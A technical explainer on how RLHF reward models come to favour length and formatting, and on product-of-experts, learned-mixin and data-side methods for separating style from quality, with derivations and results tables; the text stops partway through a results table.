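# Separating style from quality in reward models: products of experts, other decompositions and data-side fixes

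## How reward models come to favour length and formatting

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people would like more. Raters cannot read every response that a language model produces during training, so chatbot developers collect a limited set of human or AI judgements, fit the reward model to them, and use it to score the rest. The language model that learns from the scores is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

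Many reward models learn from preference judgements to score responses higher for length, bullet points or bold type, whether or not these help the reader. A policy trained to maximise that score becomes wordy and over-formatted. Decomposition methods write the reward as a style part plus a content part and discard the style part. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed the earliest of these in this field, a product of experts in which a second, smaller model captures the length signal during training. Data-side fixes change the training examples and leave the reward model's design alone.

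### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with two responses, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

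The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds and a margin of 1 means about 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This loss does not take into account why a response was chosen. Any property of the text that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not it is a good reason to prefer the response. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one, and that collecting more pairs of the same kind does not show which is which.

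The finished reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model before reinforcement learning and the second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for drifting away from it. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, $\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and it makes plain how a small bias grows. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 points for a hundred extra tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Shen and colleagues used, the optimum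 multiplies the relative probability of the longer response by $e^{2}$, or about seven.

Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, and the response with the highest reward model score is used. Only how the responses to a prompt rank matters, so a length bonus does harm only when it changes which one scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the size of the bonus also matters, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

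### Why the labels carry style

A small causal diagram shows how length and the labels come to go together.

```
thoroughness ───► quality ───► label (chosen or rejected)
     │                           ▲
     └─────────► length ─────────┘
                       raters' taste for long answers
```

Thorough answers tend to be both better and longer, so length would predict the label even if raters paid no attention to it. If raters also like long answers for their own sake, that adds a second route, shown by the lower arrow. Shen and colleagues drew a similar diagram, in which length is a nuisance feature that either shares a cause with the features that matter or enters through the raters' habits. The reward model is trained only on text and labels, so it cannot distinguish the two routes. Length is also far easier to detect than a wrong step in a proof.

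In common datasets, the chosen response is the longer one often enough that a reward model can lower its loss by learning to prefer length. In the test pairs that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, drew from OpenAssistant, a corpus of human-written and human-ranked conversations, the chosen response is longer 66% of the time. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 58% for the test split of rm-static, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic. Always picking the longer response is therefore more accurate than guessing at random. On the OpenAssistant pairs, an ordinary reward model reached 70.1%, only about four points more than this rule. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that knew only which response was longer would do best on those pairs by scoring the longer one $\ln(0.66/0.34)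 \approx 0.66$ higher, which would reduce its loss from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to about 0.641.

Formatting shows the same pattern. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from the training data for Skywork, a popular series of open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Smaller features can matter too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and bold text as separate biases, and measures each by counting the characters that produce it.

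An imbalance in the data does not prove that a reward model overuses a cue, because cues often occur together and a simple correlation can't separate their effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one cue while keeping the rest as constant as possible, then compared reward models' choices on the resulting pairs with people's choices. Averaged over five cues (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the presence of the cue correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's. Structure was the exception, as people also liked the list versions and disagreed with the reward models in only about 15% of cases.

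A stylistic confounder is a surface feature that correlates with preference labels but does not itself make a response better. Length only partly fits this definition, because a tax rule and its exceptions cannot be explained in one line, and some users explicitly ask for detail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing their own debiasing method, that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero. The difficulty remains when the problem is framed causally. If thoroughness improves an answer partly by making it longer, then length is a mediator, a step between cause and effect, and removing its influence removes some deserved credit along with the undeserved credit. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are spurious, and that doing so requires interventions, trusted labels or some other added assumption.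 Every method for separating style from quality relies on such an assumption, whether stated or not.

### How much of the early gains was length

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal, Xu and colleagues, made length a central worry. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue, in which a prompted language model wrote both the better and the worse response). Responses grew longer on all three datasets and more than doubled in length on WebGPT.

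To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the team grouped responses into 20-token length bins and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Gains within a bin cannot come from answers growing by more than a few tokens. The rest of the total gain comes from responses shifting into bins for longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "pick the longer" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
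| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward–length correlation within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over starting model, longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

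On WebGPT, length accounted for almost all of the gain. The remaining 2.0% is less reliable than it looks, because responses before and after training hardly overlapped in length and few bins held both kinds. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave 15.1%, which is still a small share. Stack had the largest share not explained by length, perhaps because its starting answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

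The team then replaced the learned reward with one based only on closeness to a target length $L$, $1 - |\mathrm{len}(y)/L - 1|$. This did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets (see table). The judges were simulated annotators built on language models, which may themselves favour long answers, but that bias probably does not explain the whole result. Taking the longest of eight samples from the starting model (last row) gave longer responses than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, yet far lower win rates. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

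They traced the problem back to the reward models, by following the margin of each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, which means the network learned little from most pairs. The pairs with large positive margins were mostly ones where the chosen response was longer. Where the network was confidently wrong, it had mostly backed the longer response against the label. So a small set of easy, length-biased pairs seems to have shaped the scores, and this would explain why the within-prompt correlations are so high when the datasets lean only mildly towards long answers. (Changes to the data helped in some settings and not in others.)

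These 2023 results come from small models, and some newer reward models are biased against length instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer. The paper counts a reward model as neutral if it picks the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or padded. All five failed this test. The oldest rewarded padding. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

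### What the usual measures catch and miss

A correction for length bias can overshoot, so a measure of the bias has to detect errors in both directions. Common measures differ in how well they do this.

The most direct measure of length bias is the correlation between reward and length. The Pearson coefficient detects only linear relationships, so a reward that rises up to 200 tokens and then falls can have a coefficient of zero while depending heavily on length. Rank correlations can handle curves that only rise or only fall, but they also miss this pattern. The result also depends on whether one pools responses to all prompts or compares responses to the same prompt, as in the table above. Best-of-N selects among responses to the same prompt, and Fein and colleagues warn that a correction that works on the pooled correlation may not carry over to best-of-N.

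Chosen-longer and rejected-longer accuracy are measured separately on test pairs where the preferred response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Always picking the longer response scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The ordinary reward model of Chen and colleagues scored 86.8% and 39.3%, the latter below chance. That of Zhao and colleagues, tested on rm-static with a newer base model, scored 80.7% and 56.9%. Because the chosen-longer group is larger, a length bias raises overall accuracy, and a fair correction may lower it. Both measures also assume that the labels are correct. When raters chose a padded answer over a better short one, a reward model that prefers the short one is marked wrong, and all such cases are in the chosen-longer group. A drop in chosen-longer accuracy may therefore mean either less bias or poorer judgement.

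RM-Bench, a test set by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), compares answers by content rather than by rater taste. Each prompt in chat, code, mathematics and safety has a good and a bad answer, each written in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine pairings per prompt. Normal accuracy averages the three in which the styles match, Easy the three in which the good answer has the richer style, and Hard the three in which the bad answer does. In 2024 the model with the best overall average scored 46.6% on Hard, below chance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports Hard scores of 86.5% and 93.5% for its two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 42% to 63% for older models.

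A high Hard score still does not prove that a reward model is neutral, and it has to be read alongside the Easy score. A model that favours short, plain answers gains on Hard and loses on Easy. SOLAR-10.7B, in the original ranking, fits this pattern, with 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. The benchmark also covers only two aspects of style, length and Markdown. The 86.5% model was among the five in which Fein and colleagues found a length-related bias.

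The remaining measures judge the policy, where the damage finally shows. A plain win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge model prefers the policy's answer to a baseline's, inherits the judge's own love of length. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with a GPT-4 judge, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) moved one and the same model from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it to be concise or detailed. Their remedy, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, is a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts:

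$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\mathrm{len}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\mathrm{len})} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the general strength of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$, the middle term for the difference in length, and the last for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging over instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would perform if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this adjustment, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a large ranking by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment treats length as an unwanted mediator, so it also removes any real improvement that came from longer answers. It doesn't correct for the judge's other preferences,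 such as one for lists, so a policy that replaced length with bullet points could seem to have stopped relying on style.

Chen and colleagues avoid the regression by plotting a win score against average response length. They train many policies with different settings and compare the best score each method reaches at a given length. A method that wins only by writing more gains no advantage in this comparison. The approach requires many training runs, and a method's best score rises with the number of settings tried, so the comparison is fair only when the rival method has had at least as much tuning. A policy can also pad simple answers and cut difficult ones short without changing its average length.

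## Why multiplying two models can remove a bias from one of them

The product of experts is older than reward models, and its original purpose had nothing to do with bias. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, combined many simple models of the same data by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result so that it sums to one:

$$p(d) = \frac{\prod_m f_m(d)}{\sum_{c}\prod_m f_m(c)}.$$

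Here $f_m(d)$ is the probability that expert $m$ assigns to a data item $d$, and the sum runs over every possible item $c$. An average of the experts is no sharper than its members, but their product can be much sharper, because an item scores well only if every expert assigns it a fair probability. In a model of sentences, for example, one expert could enforce consistent tenses and another subject-verb agreement.

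Hinton kept every expert in the finished model. What makes it possible to discard one is how they train. For the parameters $\theta_m$ of a single expert, the gradient of the log-probability of an observed item is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(d)}{\partial \theta_m} = \frac{\partial \log f_m(d)}{\partial \theta_m} - \sum_c p(c)\,\frac{\partial \log f_m(c)}{\partial \theta_m}.$$

The first term raises the expert's probability for the observed item, and the second lowers it for whatever the whole product already predicts. If the other experts predict the item well, the two terms nearly cancel and this expert hardly changes. Each expert therefore learns mainly from the items that the others predict poorly.

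### Keeping one expert and discarding the other

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used this division of labour to counter bias. One of its tasks was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the standard datasets often made contradictions by inserting a word such as "not", so a model can guess many labels from the hypothesis alone.

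Clark and colleagues first train a bias-only model (the bias expert) on the features they distrust, such as word overlap between the two sentences. They then freeze it, multiply its probabilities by those of a second, unrestricted model (the main expert), and train the main expert using this product as the combined prediction. At test time they use only the main expert.

Their justification splits the input $x$ into the distrusted features $x_s$ and everything else, $x_r$. It assumes that the two are independent given the label $c$: among examples with the same label, $x_s$ carries no information about $x_r$. Then

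$$\begin{aligned}
P(c\mid x) &\propto P(c\mid x_r)\,P(x_s\mid c, x_r)\\
&= P(c\mid x_r)\,P(x_s\mid c)\\
&\propto P(c\mid x_r)\,\frac{P(c\mid x_s)}{P(c)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is Bayes' rule, the second uses the assumption, and the third applies Bayes' rule again and drops $P(x_s)$, which is the same for every label. The bias expert estimates $P(c\mid x_s)$. For the product to match $P(c\mid x)$, the main expert has to estimate $P(c\mid x_r)$, the prediction made without the distrusted features. We usually can't train a model on $x_r$ alone, because we can't remove a feature such as length from a text. The main expert therefore receives the full text, and only the loss pushes it towards estimating $P(c\mid x_r)$.

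He, Zha and Wang (2019) independently arrived at the same product in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, by adding the two models' raw scores before converting them to probabilities. They point out that the problem is how the words in a hypothesis relate to the label in one dataset, not the words themselves, and that deleting those words would destroy the meaning of the sentence.

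### Multiplying preferences means adding rewards

A preference pair has only two possible labels, which makes the product very simple. Let $a$ be the main expert's margin for response $y_1$ over $y_2$, and $b$ the bias expert's margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the experts give $y_1$ a probability of $\sigma(a)$ and $\sigma(b)$ of winning. Since $\sigma(-a)/\sigma(a) = e^{-a}$, the renormalised product is

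$$\frac{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)+\sigma(-a)\,\sigma(-b)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}e^{-b}} = \sigma(a+b).$$

So the product is also a Bradley–Terry model, and its reward is the sum $r_{\text{main}}(x,y) + r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)$. Training fits this sum to the labels, but best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning later uses $r_{\text{main}}$ alone.

Clark and colleagues ignored the class prior $P(c)$ on practical grounds, for instance because the three inference labels are about equally common. Preference pairs give a stronger reason to drop it. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so each position wins half the time by construction, and dividing both probabilities by ½ doesn't change their ratio. With only two responses to compare, Hinton's sum over all possible data, which he needed an approximation to handle, becomes a sum of two terms.

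### The gradient when longer responses win two pairs in three

Suppose the longer response wins 2/3 of the pairs and the bias expert's only input is which response is longer. Trained alone, it learns a margin of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in favour of the longer one, since $\sigma(\ln 2) = 2/3$. We then freeze it and start training the main expert from zero. If the main expert's margin on a pair is $a$ and the bias expert's is $b$, both now counted as chosen minus rejected, the loss is $-\log\sigma(a+b)$. Its slope with respect to $a$ has size $1-\sigma(a+b)$, so the pair pushes the main expert towards the chosen response with that weight.

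| | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight without a bias expert | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total push without a bias expert | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Weight with the frozen bias expert | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total push with the frozen bias expert | 2/9 | 2/9 |

Without the bias expert, pairs that favour the longer response contribute twice as much gradient as pairs that favour the shorter one, so the main expert learns a length bonus until its length margin reaches $\ln 2$. With the bias expert, the two gradients cancel exactly. The main expert can still learn features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses of a given length, because using them lowers the loss.

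Training with the product resembles reweighting the data. Clark and colleagues included a reweighting baseline that multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias expert's probability of the correct label, which here gives the same weights of 1/3 and 2/3. The baseline's weights stay fixed, but the product's fall to 0.06 and 0.21 once the main expert has a margin of 2 in favour of the chosen response. With only two outcomes, the two methods still have the same ideal solution, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. With three or more labels, their ideal solutions can differ, and one of the tests below uses this difference.

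He et al. work out the two extreme cases. When the bias expert gives the correct label a probability of 1, the example has zero weight in training the main expert. When it gives every label the same probability, the main expert trains as usual. If the longer response won every pair, a length expert that predicted every label perfectly would leave the main expert no signal, and only new data could separate length from quality.

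The cancellation also depends on the size of the bias expert's margin. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best main expert is proportional to $P(c\mid x)$ divided by the bias expert's probability, so it learns the true log-odds minus the bias expert's margin $b$. An overconfident length expert with a margin of $\ln 4$ would therefore leave the main expert with a length penalty of $\ln 2$, and one with a margin of zero would leave the whole bonus in place.

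Xiong and colleagues found that commonly used bias experts were poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities did not match the actual frequencies. They recalibrated the experts before the second stage. On FEVER-Symmetric, a fact-checking test set that balances the giveaway wording of claims, the better of their two calibration methods raised the product's accuracy from 62.0% to 65.9%. Ordinary training reached 56.5%. On HANS, an inference test in which word overlap is misleading, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7%, but the standard deviation between runs was as high as 3.4 points.

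### What happens when length and quality are related

Independence is a strong assumption for length, because length is linked to thoroughness. Small calculations with the formula above show how the main expert goes wrong when the assumption fails.

Suppose raters ignore length. They pick the better response in 5/6 of pairs, and the better response is the longer one in 3/4 of pairs. The longer response then wins 2/3 of the time, as before, and a length-only expert again learns a margin of 0.69, this time only because length correlates with quality. The correct reward gives $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ for quality and nothing for length. To cancel the length-only expert's margin, the main expert learns 1.61 for quality and *minus* 0.69 for length, so on its own it prefers the shorter of two equally good responses by odds of two to one.

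The opposite error occurs when length and quality are unrelated but raters respond to both. Let quality again be worth 1.61 and extra length 0.69. Large differences in quality often outweigh the preference for length, so the longer response wins only about 60% of pairs and the length-only expert learns a margin of 0.39. The main expert keeps the remaining 0.30 as a length bonus. Here too, length and quality are not independent given the label, even though they are unrelated overall, because when the worse response wins, it is probably the longer one.

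Real preference data probably mix the two situations, so a frozen length expert can remove too much or too little.

### Three artificial biases and the learned mixin

Clark and colleagues tested the methods on biases they had added themselves. They put a marker token at the start of each hypothesis in MNLI, a large inference dataset, and gave the bias expert only that token. In the test set the token was random, so relying on it lowered accuracy.

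- **Indicator:** the token names the correct label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder:** the token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it almost rules out one of the three labels.
- **Dependent:** a second token, at the end of the hypothesis, shows whether the first can be trusted. In 80% of examples the first token is right nine times in ten, and in the others it is random. The bias expert does not receive the second token.

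| Accuracy with random test tokens (%) | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned mixin with entropy term | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Training on random tokens (upper bound) | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Reweighting does little to remove the Excluder bias. Ruling out one label leaves two about equally likely, so the bias expert gives the correct label a probability of roughly 50% in almost every example, and the weights are nearly equal. The product uses all the probabilities, including the low one for the excluded label, and comes within two points of the upper bound. This advantage does not carry over directly to preference pairs, where ruling out one outcome leaves only the other.

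With the Dependent bias, training the product makes the main expert overcorrect. When the second token marks the first as unreliable, the bias expert still assigns a high probability to the label named by the first token. The main expert has access to both tokens, so it learns to offset this by assigning that label a lower probability. It continues to do so after the bias expert is removed. On such examples, it gave the label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give 33%.

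A reward model has the same problem if the preference for length varies with the prompt. Suppose the longer response wins 5/6 of pairs on half of the prompts, such as requests for explanations, and 1/2 on the rest. The overall win rate of longer responses is still 2/3, as in the simple example, so a length expert that ignores the prompt learns a margin of 0.69. The main expert then learns a length bonus of 0.92 on the first kind of prompt and a penalty of 0.69 on the second.

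The learned mixin lets the strength of the bias expert vary with the input:

$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\log p_{\text{main}} + g(x)\log p_{\text{bias}}\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1+e^{\,w\cdot h(x)}\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer of the main expert and $w$ is a vector trained with it. Because $g$ is always positive, the mixin can weaken the bias expert but not reverse it. For a preference pair, the combined margin becomes $a + g(x)\,b$. On the Dependent bias, $g$ was 0.00 where the first token was unreliable and averaged 1.91 elsewhere. The main expert's average probability for the label named by an unreliable token was 34.5%, close to the unbiased 33%.

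This extra freedom also lets the main expert learn the bias itself while $g$ goes to zero everywhere. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the entropy of $\operatorname{softmax}(g(x)\log p_{\text{bias}})$. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, as they are when $g$ is zero, so the penalty discourages a $g$ near zero. On Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with distractor sentences that resemble the question, $g$ averaged 0.13 without the penalty, and the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) was 42.3, no better than ordinary training. With the penalty, $g$ averaged 5.16 and the score rose to 51.8, but the score on normal questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

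It is hard to decide how strong to make the penalty without data that lack the bias. Clark and colleagues chose its weight by looking at the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat, and the chosen values ranged from 0.005 to 2.0. So far, the mixin has not been consistently better than the plain product. On a visual question answering test with shifted answer frequencies, the mixin scored 48.7%, or 52.1% with the penalty, compared with 39.9% for the product. On HANS with BERT, a standard language model of the time, the product scored highest at 67.9%, compared with 64.0% for the mixin and 66.2% for the mixin with the penalty.

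### When both experts train at the same time

Freezing the bias expert fixes its margin in advance. If both experts train together on the product's loss alone, nothing does. The loss depends only on $a+b$, so for any number $k$ the rewards

$$r_{\text{main}} + k\cdot\text{length} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{bias}} - k\cdot\text{length}$$

fit the labels equally well. The whole length bonus may sit in the bias expert, in the main expert, or partly in each.

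How the experts split the length bonus then depends on training. In the 2/3 example, suppose each expert has one adjustable weight for length, starting at zero. Both weights receive the same gradient, so with equal learning rates each ends at half of $\ln 2$, and discarding the bias expert removes only half the bonus. If the main expert's learning rate is three times as high, it keeps three quarters of the bonus. Learning $g(x)$ makes the split undetermined again even with a frozen bias expert, because the main expert can offset any change in $g$. Xiong and colleagues exclude the mixin from their optimality result for this reason.

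Something else must therefore determine which expert learns the bias. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains both experts in one run but keeps them separate in two ways. The bias expert receives only the distrusted features and has its own loss, so it learns to predict the labels as well as those features allow. Gradients from that loss do not reach any layers the two experts share. The bias expert's margin thus moves towards the value it would have if that expert were trained alone, and in the length example the main expert again gives no bonus for length.

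Removing a bias is harder when nobody can name it in advance. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) gives both experts the full input but gives one at most half as many parameters as the other, on the theory that biases are usually simpler than the task. Training adds the smaller model's own loss, with a weight of 0.2, to the product's loss, which encourages the smaller model to learn the simple patterns.

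The training method also pushes the two experts to rely on different information. At each step, it refits the last layer of each expert so that the expert predicts the label as well as possible by itself. If both experts use the same clue, their product counts it twice and becomes overconfident. This keeps the loss higher until one expert stops using the clue.

In their control experiments, the method's success depended on the size gap between the experts. When both experts had the same architecture, results were often worse than without debiasing, and the supposed bias expert often matched or beat the main expert on ordinary test data. Training the smaller model first and freezing it did not help either, as the main expert always did poorly and sometimes fell almost to chance. The smaller model had probably learned much of the real task, which the product then steered the main expert away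 from.

He and colleagues saw a milder form of this with a bias expert that received the words of both sentences but not their order. It reached 81.2% accuracy on SNLI, another inference dataset, so it had evidently learned real meaning as well as bias. Including it in the product lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.8% to 84.7%. The accuracy of a weaker model, which also ignores word order, fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. This suggests that the bias expert for a reward model should be narrow. A network that takes the whole response as input can learn quality as well as length, and this risk also applies to the smaller model of Shen and colleagues.

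### Gains and costs outside the artificial tests

In most experiments on natural datasets, accuracy rises on a test set built so that relying on the bias fails, and falls somewhat on ordinary test data, where the bias still helps. In Clark and colleagues' BERT experiment, the product raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3% with no loss on ordinary claims. With InferSent, an older and weaker model, they gained 4.8 points on hard SNLI examples but lost 3.9 on the standard test set.

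The same paper also combined several bias experts by adding their log-probabilities, and found that each one protects only against the cue it models. A main expert trained against hypothesis-only cues improved on examples where those cues fail, but scored 1.5 points below ordinary training on HANS. Adding an expert for word overlap gave gains of 1.1 points on the hard examples and 6.2 points on HANS.

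The closest precedent for length in this literature is less encouraging. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, built a bias expert from the lengths of the premise and hypothesis. Its accuracy was only 6.1 points above always guessing the most common label, so there was little length bias to remove. Training with the product raised accuracy on a test of mismatched lengths from 82.2% to 82.7%, but lowered it from 83.5% to 80.9% on MNLI and from 63.8% to 59.5% on HANS. When they multiplied in experts for word overlap, partial input and length together, accuracy on the length test fell to 79.9%, below that of ordinary training.

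Later work strengthens the bias expert without naming the bias. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, train a separate small classifier for each label, freeze them, and use their combined output in the product. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 72.6% on HANS and from 33.5% to 58.1% on PAWS, a set of misleading paraphrase pairs. On ordinary data, it fell by 1.8 points for inference and 4.2 for paraphrases. Their training loss also includes the main expert's ordinary loss at a weight of 0.3, which limits how far the main expert can depart from the labels. In the length example, such a term would leave about 0.17 of the original 0.69 bonus.

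The name "product of experts" is sometimes used for a different method. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) weights training examples instead of multiplying probabilities. An example's weight falls as the bias model's confidence in its top label rises, even when that label is wrong. The paper reports almost unchanged SNLI accuracy (89.1% against 89.3%) and a drop in agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%. In the length example, this method would have no effect, because the length expert is 67% confident on every pair. All the weights would be equal, and the main expert would learn the full length bonus.

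## The product-of-experts reward model and its results

Shen and colleagues published their product-of-experts reward model in December 2023. They wanted to remove length bias without giving either expert explicit information about length, so their bias expert receives the whole response, as the main expert does, and has no training loss of its own. They adopted joint training from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, whose bias expert had both a restricted input and a separate loss. Shen and colleagues instead rely on a small network, a higher learning rate and noisy input to make the bias expert capture length bias.

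### How the two experts train together

The preference data came from rm-static and from HH, Anthropic's full collection of about 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model, LLaMA or the multilingual BLOOMZ, on instructions and conversations. Both the main expert and the policy start from this model.
2. Give the main expert a final linear layer that outputs one number. Do the same for a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ, which becomes the bias expert.
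3. Run each preference pair through both experts, adding Gaussian noise to the bias expert's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network).
4. Combine the two experts' scores and train both on the same loss.
5. Discard the bias expert and run PPO with the main expert's score alone.

The small size and the noise are meant to keep the bias expert from learning content. A small network should learn coarse patterns more readily than fine differences between answers. The noise obscures which tokens a response contains but not how many there are, so the bias expert can still learn length. Neither measure stops the main expert from learning length too, since this is as easy for a large network as for a small one. The bias expert's higher learning rate should prevent that by letting it learn the length bonus first, leaving little of it for the main expert to learn.

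Joint training on the product's loss alone does not determine how the experts split the bonus, so the split depends on the ratio of their learning rates. Shen and colleagues describe the bias expert's rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the rates they list, $8\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, differ by a factor of only 1.6. If each expert had just one weight for length, the main expert would keep 25% of the bonus at a ratio of three and 38% at a ratio of 1.6. The noise may also filter less than it appears to. If it is independent from token to token, it largely averages out over a long response, and a network could still detect the general topic or tone.

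The printed formula for the combined reward cannot be right as it stands. With $r_\phi$ for the main expert and $r_\psi$ for the bias expert, it reads

$$\hat r(x,y) = \operatorname{Softmax}\big(\log r_\phi(x,y) + \log r_\psi(x,y)\big),$$

and the loss then applies a sigmoid to the difference in $\hat r$ between the two responses. Rewards can be negative, as many of the paper's own average scores are, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The softmax causes a separate problem. Taken over the two responses, it gives two probabilities, which differ by at most 1, so the loss could never fall below 0.31 even if the experts ranked every pair perfectly.

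Both problems disappear if each expert gives a response the positive strength $e^{r}$, whose logarithm is simply $r$, and if the softmax replaces the sigmoid instead of preceding it. The probability of the chosen response is then

$$\sigma\Big(\big[r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big] + \big[r_\psi(x,y_w)-r_\psi(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

This is the sum of margins that a product of two Bradley–Terry models requires.

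### Shorter answers and a weaker link to length

The experiments used BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca (an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA) as policies. Each length entry in the table gives the average output length for the starting model, then after PPO with an ordinary reward model, then after PPO with the main expert. The lengths are evidently in characters, since several averages exceed the 512-token output limit.

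| | BLOOMZ | LLaMA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward–length rank correlation, ordinary → main expert | 0.387 → 0.235 | 0.263 → 0.242 | 0.179 → 0.135 |
| Pearson correlation, ordinary → main expert | 0.393 → 0.299 | 0.277 → 0.221 | 0.177 → 0.149 |
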